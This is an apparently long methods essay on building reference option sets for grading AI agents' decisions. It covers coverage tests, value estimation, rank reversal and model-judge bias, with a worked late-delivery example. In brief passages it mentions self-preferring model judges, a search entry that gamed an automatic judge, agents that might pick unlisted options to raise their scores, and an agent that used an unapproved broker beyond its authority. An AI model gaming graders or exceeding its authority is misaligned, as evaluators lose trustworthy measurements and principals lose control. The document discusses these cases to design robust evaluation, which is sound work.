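The closest published test is by Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. They compared 11 search systems on four collections and left out each of six model families in turn. This reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on one collection, 8 on another, 1 on the third and none on the last. They report that judging each newcomer's results removes all 19 reversals. That is true almost by definition, because they treated the ranking from the complete pool as correct. It is still sensible for the compilers of an option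 set to collect proposals from each new agent's model and value any that are new.

The test won't catch every advantage a contributor has. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for translation and then score the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first on average. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave itself an average rank of 1.12, while the other two models gave it 1.56 and 1.78. The bias was smaller when an independent program did the scoring. A model that proposes options therefore shouldn't also value them, particularly if the compilers will use the list to grade an agent built on that model.

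Removing the options that only the withheld source proposed isn't enough if other sources saw its proposals. An expert who read the models' list may have suggested an option they would not have thought of otherwise. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) describes a similar problem with software that used earlier judgments to choose which document people should judge next, so the researchers had to simulate the whole process again. Compilers can rerun the later rounds without the withheld source, or apply the test only to options from the first round, when the sources worked independently.

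### Hiding options the compilers should find

To test whether the list-building process finds good options, someone outside the project can collect some, hide them, and count how many the compilers find. Medical librarians test search filters in a similar way. Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, started with the trials included in 105 published reviews. The MEDLINE database contained 1,456 of them, and the broadest filter found 1,422, or 98%. Counting the trials that weren't in MEDLINE would have lowered its score to about 70%. Hidden options likewise need to pass the screening tests first, so that the compilers aren't penalized for leaving out infeasible ones.

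Suppose a separate panel supplies two good options for each of ten purchasing decisions, and the compilers find 17 of the 20. The estimated coverage is 85%. With $\hat p = 0.85$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval is

$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

which gives about 64% to 95%. The process might miss a third of good options or only one in twenty. Finding 85 of 100 would narrow the interval to 77% to 91%, and Sampson and colleagues recommend using about 100 known studies from several reviews. Even then, the interval is valid only if the hidden options are a random sample of the good ones. Options from records are probably easier to find than average, because someone has already used or considered them.

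Lawyers who use software to search for evidence can apply an all-or-nothing version of this test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the Target Method, which hides ten randomly chosen relevant documents and stops the search when the software has found them all. If the software has found a fraction $r$ of all relevant documents, the chance that it has found all ten is $r^{10}$. That chance is 5% when $r$ is 0.74, so a search that passes has probably found at least 74%. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) extends the method to other targets. Showing 90% coverage with the same confidence would take about 30 hidden options. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that a single mistake in judging a document's relevance can have large consequences under this rule, so for option sets it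 is safer to report the share of hidden options found.

The hidden options should come from people, because a competent model can reproduce what another model wrote, as *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out about model-written answer keys. They should also be new to the compilers. *The NICE search filters for treating and managing COVID-19* used a newly collected set of studies for validation because the filters had been developed with in-house data. Compilers who tuned their prompts on old purchasing tickets need different tickets for the test.

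Published options may be in a model's training data, so unpublished records are safer. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared lists of objectives from GPT-4o Mini, now an old model, with expert lists from six papers. The model's lists had a median completeness score of 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, but its two lists for one paper scored 6 and 5.5. That paper's objectives came from public documents, which the model may have seen.

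Compilers also need to edit a record before using it. *Before the Action* (2026) presents 988 cases made from experts' finished documents. Each case includes only what was known before the conclusion and hides the experts' hypotheses. The researchers checked for leaks and checked whether the remaining facts supported the hidden hypotheses. For a purchasing ticket, the compilers would keep the text up to the supplier's notice and hide what the buyer did next.

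The credit given for partial matches can change measured coverage considerably. In *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025), a system that tried to rediscover known chemistry hypotheses recalled 40.4% of their components when any resemblance counted, but 23.0% when closer matches earned more credit. People also disagree about which options a text contains. When two annotators working with Kostiuk and colleagues extracted actions from the same Reddit comments, an average of 36% of the actions were on only one annotator's list. The compilers should therefore apply their equivalence rule without changing it and have two people check each match.

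That Reddit study also included a small test of whether models find the options people value. The models matched only 2% to 7% of the actions that advice seekers said they had taken or would take, hardly better than their low match rate for all suggestions.

Tracing each hidden option that is missing from the final list shows where the process failed. If nobody proposed the option, the compilers need better sources or prompts. If somebody did, the mistake was in screening or merging, and more proposals won't help.

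### Paying people to beat the list

Regret depends on the best option, so the compilers should search specifically for an option better than any on their list. They can give several people the decision record and the list with its values, let them use any models or tools, and offer a bonus for any feasible option worth more than the current best. They should warn these people that the list is probably incomplete, as Bond and colleagues warned their students. This procedure is untested for option sets.

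The compilers should set the budget and the stopping rule in advance, or they may be tempted to stop as soon as they like the result. For the late delivery, they might pay five people to search for two hours each and stop when all five have finished. If a better option exists and each searcher has a 40% chance of finding it, all five will miss it 8% of the time. Results from many decisions are more informative. If searches failed on all of 20 decisions, the compilers could be 95% confident that the same search would succeed on no more than 14% of similar decisions.

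A search may appear to succeed by chance. Suppose the searchers submit ten equally good options and three experts value each one, with the standard error of 8.7 points calculated earlier. The option with the highest average would look about 13 points better than it is. A new panel should therefore value the winning option and the current best before the compilers pay the bonus or change the list.

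### Coverage by number, probability and value

Coverage by number is the share of serious, feasible options that are on the list. Coverage by probability is the chance that the next proposal from the same sources is already on it. Coverage by value measures how close the best listed option comes to the best feasible one:

$$\text{coverage by value} = \frac{v(\text{best listed}) - v(\text{worst feasible})}{v(\text{best feasible}) - v(\text{worst feasible})}$$

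Suppose the second supplier has sold out, and there are ten feasible responses to the late delivery. The sister plant is worth 85 points, air freight 55, and the other eight between 20 and 55. The sources propose the sister plant only once in a hundred runs, and it is the one option missing from the list.

| Type of coverage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9/10 | 90% |
| Probability | 1 − 0.01 | 99% |
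| Value | (55 − 20)/(85 − 20) | 54% |

An agent that pays for air freight would get a relative grade of 1.00 when it deserves 0.54. The compilers can't calculate coverage by value until they know about the better option. If a paid search finds the sister plant, they learn that coverage by value was at most 54%. It was lower if an even better option exists.

### What to report

Each test can reveal different faults.

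| Fault | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The list favors agents built on a contributor's model | Leave out each model family |
| The list depends heavily on one expert or archive | Leave out each source |
| The process misses or wrongly removes good options | Hide known options |
| The best option is missing | Pay people to beat the list |
| No source can conceive of an option | None |

A published reference option set should report:

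- the decision record and the equivalence rule, with their dates
- each source, how many options it proposed and how many only it found
- the value of tau and the largest fall in rank when each family is left out
- where the hidden options came from, how many the compilers found, the 95% interval, and the names and values of those they missed
- the budget, stopping rule and result of the paid search
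- coverage by number, probability and value, with the method behind each figure and "unknown" where there is no good estimate

All three tests miss options that no source can produce. Removing a source can't reveal an option that every source missed, someone has to think of an option before hiding it, and paid searchers can submit only what occurs to them. Sampson and colleagues warn that a search can find nearly everything the other searches found even when its true recall is close to zero.

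Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge that some "magical" search method might find relevant documents that every other method had missed. Only judging the whole collection could rule this out. They think such a method is unlikely to be scored unfairly, because that would require it to rank many of these documents above the known ones on many topics. This reasoning doesn't apply to option sets, where one missing option can be enough to change the grades.

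## How the size and make-up of the list change the grade

The compilers must put an ex ante value on every option before they can grade a decision. The grade depends on those values and on which other options are listed, so adding an option that the agent would never have chosen can noticeably change the agent's grade.

### Where the values come from

The compilers can run the options in a simulator, use models as judges, or ask experts to rate them. Experts' ratings vary, so the average of three has the standard error of 8.7 points calculated earlier. A larger panel reduces that error but won't remove mistakes that all the experts share, such as an outdated estimate of air freight costs.

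A simulator can run each option many times and average the results. Suppose waiting earns 100 points if the supplier delivers on time, which has a probability of 0.2, and nothing otherwise. Single runs then have a standard deviation of 40 points, so 100 runs give a standard error of 4 points and 1,600 runs give a standard error of 1. But if the simulator wrongly uses a probability of 0.3, the average for waiting will be about 30 points instead of 20, however many runs the compilers use.

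Model judges are cheap, but their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the average of ten judges is only as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones, so if each has a standard deviation of 15 points, their average still has a standard error of 13.6. It makes sense to use models for a first pass and save the experts' time for the options near the top and bottom of the list and the ones agents chose, because regret and the relative grade don't use any other values.

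### One choice on several lists

Suppose the compilers start with only waiting (20 points), air freight (55) and the second supplier (70). Adding the sister plant (85) lowers the second supplier's relative grade from 1.00 to 50/65, or 0.77, as in the earlier screening example.

The table shows how the list affects the grade of an agent that pays for air freight. In the third column, the compilers add the option of canceling the late orders, worth 0 points. In the last column, they split waiting into three variants that differ only in the wording of the message to customers. A good equivalence rule would prevent this split.

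| Score for air freight | Original three | Add the sister plant | Add canceling | Split waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Regret | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Relative grade | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Grade with waiting fixed as zero | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of other options beaten | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Same share, with variants counted once | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

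Only the ex ante value stays the same throughout, but it can't show whether the agent missed something better. Of the three changes, only the sister plant affects regret. The share of options beaten is the least stable score, since every new entry changes it.

Within one decision, none of these changes can put a worse choice ahead of a better one, but they can change which agent has the higher average over several decisions. Suppose agent P pays for air freight and agent Q orders from the second supplier, and in another decision P gets a relative grade of 0.90 and Q gets 0.65. With the original three options, Q has the higher average, 0.83 to 0.80. Adding the sister plant as an option shrinks the gap between their late-delivery grades from 0.30 to 0.23, so P leads by 0.72 to 0.71, although neither agent chose the sister plant.

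Average regret doesn't have this problem. When two agents face the same decision and choose options $a$ and $b$, the value of the best option cancels out:

$$\text{regret}(b) - \text{regret}(a) = v(a) - v(b)$$

Adding or removing other options therefore can't reverse a ranking by average regret. But the average means little unless the values are in the same units for every decision.

### Why long lists look harder

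So far the values have been exact. In practice, the "best" option is the one with the highest estimate, which may be high partly by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. Write $\hat v$ for an estimated value and $v$ for the true one, and let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

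$$\hat v(i) - v(i) \;\ge\; \hat v(i) - v(j) \;\ge\; \hat v(j) - v(j)$$

The first inequality holds because $j$ is truly at least as good as $i$, and the second because $i$ has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages at least zero.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. If $n$ options are equally good and have independent, normal errors, the expected highest estimate exceeds the truth by

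$$\int x\, n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

standard deviations, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The formula follows from the distribution of a maximum, which Ben-Haim (2019) derives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

| Equally good options | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points with three experts |
|---|---|---|
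| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 19 |

An agent that picks any one of ten equally good options will therefore appear to have an average regret of 13 points, or 19 points with fifty options, even though no option was better than the one it picked.

The highest-rated option is overrated most when the options are equally good. Air freight, the second supplier and the sister plant are 15 points apart, which is 1.7 standard errors with three experts. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some faulty simulation results in the original paper with larger ones. Interpolating between the corrected figures gives an average overrating of about 2.4 points for the highest-rated option, which would be the right one 89% of the time.

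Those 2.4 points overstate the error in the grade. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes between how far the highest estimate exceeds its own option's true value and how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. Only the second amount, about 0.7 points here, affects an agent's regret. The other 1.7 points are what someone would lose on average by choosing the highest-rated option instead of the best one.

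An error that adds the same amount to every option's value changes neither regret nor the relative grade. Smith and Winkler likewise expect a smaller overestimate when errors are positively correlated. The compilers should therefore have the same experts rate every option and run every option in the simulator under the same random conditions.

### Correcting the best value

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. In the simplest version, the corrected value is

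$$v^* = m + b(\hat v - m) \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $m$ is the average value of the options, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their true values, and $s$ is the standard error of the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to the average. *SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to a system that repeatedly kept whichever prompt tested best, which made its measured gain of 29.4% too optimistic.

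For the four late-delivery options, $m$ is 57.5. The ratings have a variance of 775, of which 75 is the error of a three-expert panel, so $\tau^2$ is 700 and $b$ is 0.90. The sister plant drops from 85 to 82.3 and the second supplier from 70 to 68.8. The regret of choosing the second supplier falls from 15 to 13.5, but its relative grade is still 0.77 because the gaps between the values all shrank by the same factor.

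The correction can change which option is best if some ratings are noisier than others. Suppose only one expert rated a fifth option and gave it 90 points. Its standard error is 15, so $b$ is 0.76. With the same $m$ and $\tau$, the correction lowers its score to 82.1, just below the sister plant's.

Four options are far too few to estimate $\tau$ reliably, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior. Compilers should estimate $\tau$ from many similar decisions.

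Evaluators who have only one decision can use cross-fitting. Half the panel picks the best option and the other half supplies its value, and the two halves then swap roles. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitting removed bias best when the alternatives were nearly equal, but uncorrected estimates did best when the differences were large.

### When adding an option reverses the others

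Decision theorists call the set of available options a menu. Adding an option to the menu never changes how expected utility ranks the others, but it can change how minimax regret ranks them. Minimax regret is a rule for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities. It finds the largest regret each option could have in any state of the world, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

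In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) imagine a robot that falls down the stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't.

| Option | Payoff if one broke | Payoff if ten broke | Largest regret | Largest regret with the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
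| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back for more | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check the box first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New option with doubled stakes | 20,000 | −20,000 | not listed | 20,000 |

Adding the new option reverses the order of the other two, so continuing replaces checking as the best choice, even though the new option itself ties for last. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding a suitable option can make any existing option win under this rule, provided the existing option has the lowest cost in at least one scenario.

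When experts disagree, adding an option to the list could reverse the ranking of two options already on it. Suppose half the panel values the second supplier at 90 points and the other half at 50, while everyone values air freight at 55 and waiting at 20. The second supplier's largest regret is 5 and air freight's is 35. If the list also includes paying the original supplier for a weekend shift, which the first group values at 30 points and the second at 95, the second supplier's largest regret rises to 45 and air freight's only to 40, so air freight now ranks higher. Averaging the two groups' regrets, or reporting them separately, is safer than grading by the worst case.

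Filler options are less of a danger here because, under one of Halpern and Leung's axioms for the rule, adding options that are never strictly best in any state leaves the order unchanged.

Methods that combine several criteria can have a similar problem, called rank reversal. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that it happens in the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), Thomas Saaty's widely used method for weighing criteria. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) recounts that adding or deleting a copy of one option can reverse the order of others.

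Suppose air freight scores 9 for speed and 2 for cheapness, the second supplier scores 3 and 9, and the two criteria count equally. If the compilers divide each score by the total for its criterion, the second supplier leads by 0.53 to 0.47. If they list the second supplier twice, the totals grow, and air freight leads by 0.35 to 0.325. Averaging the original scores avoids this reversal, because the second supplier gets 6 and air freight gets 5.5 however many times the list includes the second supplier.

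AI benchmarks have the same weakness. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 language models on accuracy, speed and brevity and averaged the three ranks. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus (though not GPT-3.5), lowered Claude's speed rank and put GPT-3.5 ahead. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects. Comparing each pair of models by the majority of criteria would prevent these reversals, but it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles occurred in 51 subjects.

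### Scores that resist copies

A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a standard way of training language models on human preferences lacks this property. This method ranks answers by their average win rate, which is much like the share of options beaten, so near-copies distort the ranking. The paper's fix is to give less weight to answers that resemble others.

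Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, develop general rules for such weights, but users have to supply their own measure of how far apart two items are. For a reference option set, the two-level list is a simple substitute that gives each broad option the same weight and divides that weight among its variants. Air freight then has half the weight again, even after the compilers split waiting into three variants.

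Some clone-resistant methods don't produce a grade. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that assigns probabilities to a top tier of models and isn't affected by copies, even inferior ones. It could help compilers find the leading options from pairwise comparisons, but it wouldn't show how much worse the agent's choice was than those options.

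Exact copies don't affect regret if they all have the same value, but they do if each copy gets its own rating. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a "lottery ticket" effect in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. On sites that rank models by users' votes, a company that submits several copies of a model gets several chances at a lucky score. Their solution is to have each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores.

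Suppose the sister plant is on the list three times, and a separate panel of three experts rates each entry. The highest of the three ratings will be about 7 points too high on average. That raises the second supplier's regret from 15 to about 22 and lowers its relative grade from 0.77 to about 0.69. The compilers can prevent this by merging duplicates before anyone rates them.

### How much should the list matter?

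A grade should depend partly on the list, because the grade is meant to show whether the agent overlooked something better. Some defenders of AHP go further and argue that adding copies of an option can legitimately change the ranking, for example because an option is worth less when it is no longer scarce. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal limits where the method is suitable but doesn't invalidate it.

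The objection is that the grade then partly measures how hard the compilers searched. Two teams with different budgets could give the same decision different grades, and a developer could raise an agent's relative grade by getting a terrible option onto the list.

The grade should depend on the best option, provided it is feasible and the agent could have found out about it, but not on the worst option or the number of copies of an option. The scarcity argument doesn't change this, because any real effect of one option on another should be included in their values. For example, if a third supplier would make a good fallback for the second, the compilers can raise the second supplier's value.

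Regret is therefore the best main score when all the decisions use the same units. When they don't, the compilers can use a grade that sets zero at a standard option, such as waiting, instead of at the worst option on the list. Options worse than the standard one then get negative grades, and the grade is undefined if the standard option is the best on the list.

### A sensitivity report

Before seeing any results, the compilers should also choose several ways to change the list. They should then grade the agents again with each version and publish how often the ranking changes. Each agent keeps the value of its own choice even when that option is off the list. For agents P and Q, the average relative grades would look like this.

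| Change to the late-delivery list | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four options) | 0.72 | 0.71 | P |
| Drop the sister plant | 0.80 | 0.83 | Q |
| Drop waiting | 0.45 | 0.58 | Q |
| Drop air freight | 0.72 | 0.71 | P |
| Drop the second supplier | 0.72 | 0.71 | P |
| Add canceling the late orders | 0.77 | 0.74 | P |
| Split waiting into three | 0.72 | 0.71 | P |
| Merge the second supplier with the sister plant, at 85 points | 0.72 | 0.83 | Q |

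The order flips in 3 of the 7 changes, so P's lead means very little. If the compilers ranked the agents by average regret instead, dropping or adding options could not flip the order. Merging options still could, because it changes the value of Q's choice.

The compilers should also test the effect of errors in the values by redrawing each value at random within its standard error. With three experts, the second supplier would fall below air freight in about 11% of draws, which could reverse a ranking by either score.

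With many decisions and agents, the compilers can generate a thousand altered versions of the lists and report how often the order of each pair of agents flips. They might call two agents tied if their order flips in more than 10% of versions. Any threshold is arbitrary, and the percentage depends on the mix of changes, so the report should also give the flips for each type of change. A reader who is sure that the sister plant and waiting both belong on the list, and that the second supplier is a separate option, can then ignore all three flips in the table.

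## Grading a choice that is not on the list

Suppose the compilers didn't think of borrowing spare stock from the sister plant, so the list for the late delivery has only waiting (20 points), air freight (55) and using the second supplier (70). An agent then finds the spare stock and borrows it, which is worth 85 points. This was the best decision available, but the grader has no value for it because it isn't on the list.

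This problem gets worse as agents improve, because stronger agents are more likely to think of options the sources missed. If the best option is missing from the lists for 20 of 100 decisions and unlisted options earn zero, an agent that always makes the best choice averages 0.80. It ranks below an agent that averages 0.85 by always picking a fairly good listed option. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, warn of the same problem in search evaluation, where comparisons become unreliable once new systems are far better than the ones that supplied the pool.

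### Four treatments

The table shows the relative grades of two agents under each treatment.

| Treatment of the unlisted option | Agent that borrows from the sister plant | Agent that orders from the second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as bad | 0 | 1.00 |
| Leave the decision out | No grade | 1.00 |
| Match it to the nearest listed option | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge it afresh and add it | 1.00 | 0.77 |

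Counting an unlisted choice as bad takes little effort and stops agents from earning credit for nonsense. But it gives the agent that found the stock the same grade as one that did nothing.

Leaving an unlisted choice ungraded excuses terrible choices, although it seems more neutral. If canceling wasn't on the list, an agent that canceled every customer order would get no grade for it. Agents could even raise their scores by choosing something unlisted whenever a decision was hard.

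The listed option closest to the sister plant is probably the second supplier, since both mean getting the parts elsewhere. Matching them gives the right grade by luck, but it hides the 15-point difference between the two choices. Matching to the closest option would also pair the unapproved broker with the second supplier, giving full marks to an agent that exceeded its authority.

The compilers rank the two agents correctly only if they judge the unlisted option afresh and add it to the list. If they value the option but don't add it, the agent that chose it gets a grade of 65/50, or 1.30, and a regret of −15. Those figures make no sense as final scores, but they are a useful sign that the list was missing a better option.

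### Measures that skip or estimate

Search researchers tried to solve this with new measures before they had language models to fill the gaps. In 2004 Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees proposed bpref, which ignores unjudged documents and looks at how often a system ranks known irrelevant documents above known relevant ones:

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r\left(1-\frac{n_r}{\min(R,N)}\right)$$

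$R$ and $N$ are the numbers of documents that people judged relevant and irrelevant. The sum covers the relevant documents that the system returned, and $n_r$ is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above document $r$, capped at $\min(R,N)$.

Suppose assessors have judged two documents relevant and several irrelevant. A new system returns three unjudged documents, then a relevant one, an irrelevant one and the other relevant one. Its bpref is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75, whether the three unjudged documents are excellent or useless. Bpref therefore has the same weakness as leaving a decision out of the score.

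Inferred average precision, which Emine Yilmaz and Javed Aslam introduced in 2006, estimates what the missing judgments would have been. Ordinary average precision calculates, at each relevant document, what share of the results down to that point are relevant. When people have judged only a random sample of the pool, the inferred version estimates that share for a relevant document at rank $k$ as

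$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,c\,q$$

where $c$ is the share of the documents above it that are in the pool and $q$ is the share of the judged ones above it that are relevant. (The full formula also has a small smoothing term.) For a document at rank 11, with all ten documents above it in the pool and three of the four judged ones relevant, the estimate is 0.77. If five of the ten are from outside the pool, it falls to 0.43, because the measure treats those five as irrelevant. The measure therefore works for gaps that the researchers chose at random, but not for documents that only a new system finds.

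The equivalent for options would be to give an unlisted option the average value of the listed ones, which here is 48 points, for a grade of 0.57. This would be fair if agents chose unlisted options at random, but it will usually grade a strong agent too low and a weak one too high.

### Filling the gaps with a model

Language models made it practical to judge the missing documents instead. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) randomly deleted up to 90% of the relevant judgments from three search collections and had models replace them. With 90% deleted, system rankings based on GPT-3.5's replacements had a Kendall's tau of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original rankings, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 when counting missing documents as irrelevant.

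That test was easier than the real problem, because a new system's missing judgments are concentrated in the documents that only it found rather than spread at random. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by withholding the judgments of each system's unique documents in turn. When GPT-3.5 filled in the missing judgments, systems with more unjudged documents in their top ten ended up further from their true rank.

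Llama-3.1 kept systems near their true rank however large the gaps were. The paper suggests this is because Llama agreed better with people, but only a fine-tuned version did. The prompted version, which filled the gaps, had a kappa below 0.06 with human judges, compared with 0.24 for GPT-3.5, so Llama's success is hard to explain and may not carry over.

GPT-3.5 did much better when it judged every document in the pool. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking, despite the low kappa. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, an earlier workshop paper by Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, therefore recommends having the model judge the whole pool, so that its biases affect every system.

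The same reasoning applies to options. Suppose a model overvalues everything by 10 points, and the compilers use it to value only the sister plant. The list then gives the sister plant 95 points instead of 85, which raises the second supplier's regret from 15 to 25 and lowers its grade from 0.77 to 0.67. If the model values all four options, the error cancels out.

Gienapp and colleagues instead trained a small model for each search topic to imitate the one person who had judged it. They compared the resulting system rankings with the human ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

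| How the gaps were filled | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Treat unjudged documents as irrelevant | −0.18 |
| GPT-4o with no examples, two prompts | 0.31 and 0.63 |
| GPT-4o with eight judged examples, same prompts | 0.35 and 0.80 |
| Small model trained on 64 judgments per topic | 0.84 |
| Small model trained on 256 judgments per topic | 0.97 |

Ten options are far too few to train such a model. But the results suggest that a judge needs to learn the original panel's standards, and that a generic prompt is a poor substitute.

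Hybrid pooling divides the judging between people and a model from the start. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) used human judgments for each system's top three results and had a small Llama model judge those ranked fourth to tenth. They then scored how well the judgments preserved the original conclusions about which systems differed significantly, with 1 being a perfect score. On a collection of short passages, the human judgments alone scored 0.73, and adding the model's judgments raised the score to 0.92. When the human judgments covered a random tenth of the pool instead, the same method scored only 0.77.

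On a collection of long news articles, adding the model's judgments lowered the score from 0.83 to at most 0.79. The 0.79 came from having a model first describe what the human judges seemed to count as relevant, then using this description to judge the rest. Compilers could similarly record the reasons behind the panel's values while the experts are still available. They should also have people value every unlisted option that an agent chose, and use a model only for those that agents mentioned and rejected.

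### The generosity objection

A common objection is that model judges are too generous. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested four models on two collections. Given only the search query, the models called 71% of documents relevant in one collection, compared with 44% for people, and 63% in the other, compared with 32%. A generous judge could rate a mediocre unlisted option as the new best one, which would lower every other agent's grade.

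One response is to give the judge better criteria. When Keller and colleagues added a written description of what the searcher wanted and what should count as relevant, the shares fell to 60% and 51%, still far above the human figures. For options, the decision record provides these criteria, and a judge should never value an option without it.

Another approach is to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. In the simplest version, if a judge approves 90% of good options, 30% of bad ones, and 60% of all the options in a set, then (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or half, of the options are good. This corrects an average over many options, but it can't show whether a particular option, such as the sister plant, is good.

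Neither reply addresses a judge that favors the same options as the agent. Otero and Parapar describe a 2024 search entry whose makers deliberately ranked its results with a model prompted to act as a judge. The entry placed 5th under an automatic judge and 28th under human judges. An agent that picks whatever its underlying model rates highly could do equally well with a similar judge, so people should check any option that would become the new best.

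### How the list can anchor the grader

A grader who can see the list may treat it as the complete set of acceptable answers. No study has tested this directly with option sets, but several have given model judges a reference answer.

Good references help models grade more accurately. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models pick which of two answers people had preferred. The models were right 79.1% of the time with a reference answer and 73.7% without one. But the prompt included an instruction to discourage content that went beyond the reference. A grader with that instruction would penalize the agent for finding the sister plant.

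Bad references can mislead a grader. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave the grading models false solutions to physics questions. The models followed them and marked less accurately, although they still ranked the answers in much the same order.

Judge models don't always follow the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by the reference anyway. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it relied on its own knowledge, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Most test designers want a judge that follows the reference, but such a judge is also more likely to reject a good choice that the list omits.

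Seeing an earlier score also influences a judge's rating. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models give 20 texts ratings out of 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4. Seven models then gave lower ratings on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, at 0.71 points. In a follow-up test, a warning to disregard this information did not reduce the effect.

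Even when the list is hidden, a judge may first come up with its own best answer and anchor on that. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) points out that a judge who is confident in a wrong answer will penalize correct ones. Using several judges makes it less likely that one such mistake will decide the value. Judging in two stages also helps. In the second stage of *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), judges see the reference but can still accept other valid solutions. Similarly, the grader could value the choice without the list, then compare it with the list and explain any change to the value.

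### A procedure for adding an option

This procedure is untested as a whole, but each step guards against a problem described above.

1. Someone who won't value the option rewrites the agent's choice in the style of the list, leaving out the agent's name, its reasoning and the outcome.
2. Two people apply the equivalence rule. If the choice matches a listed option, it gets that option's value and the process ends.
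3. The compilers screen it against the original decision record. If it fails, it stays off the list, and they report the violation separately.
4. A panel values it blind, mixed in with options already on the list and a few unlisted ones that no agent chose.
5. The compilers convert the new value to the old scale, publish a new version of the list and regrade every agent.

The extra options in step 4 keep the panel from guessing which one the agent picked. Those already on the list also link the two scales. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) notes that a model's rating of a response can depend on which other examples it has seen, and shows the judge a scored example to steady its scale. Scores can act as anchors, so it is safer to show the listed options without their values and adjust the scale afterwards.

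Suppose the new panel gives waiting 30 points, air freight 58, the second supplier 70 and the sister plant 82. The old values of the first three were 20, 55 and 70, so the conversion is

$$v_{\text{old}} = 20 + 1.25\,(v_{\text{new}} - 30)$$

and the sister plant is worth 85 points on the old scale. Real ratings won't fit a line this neatly. If the old options fall far from any line, the panels disagree about more than the scale, and the new panel should value the whole list again.

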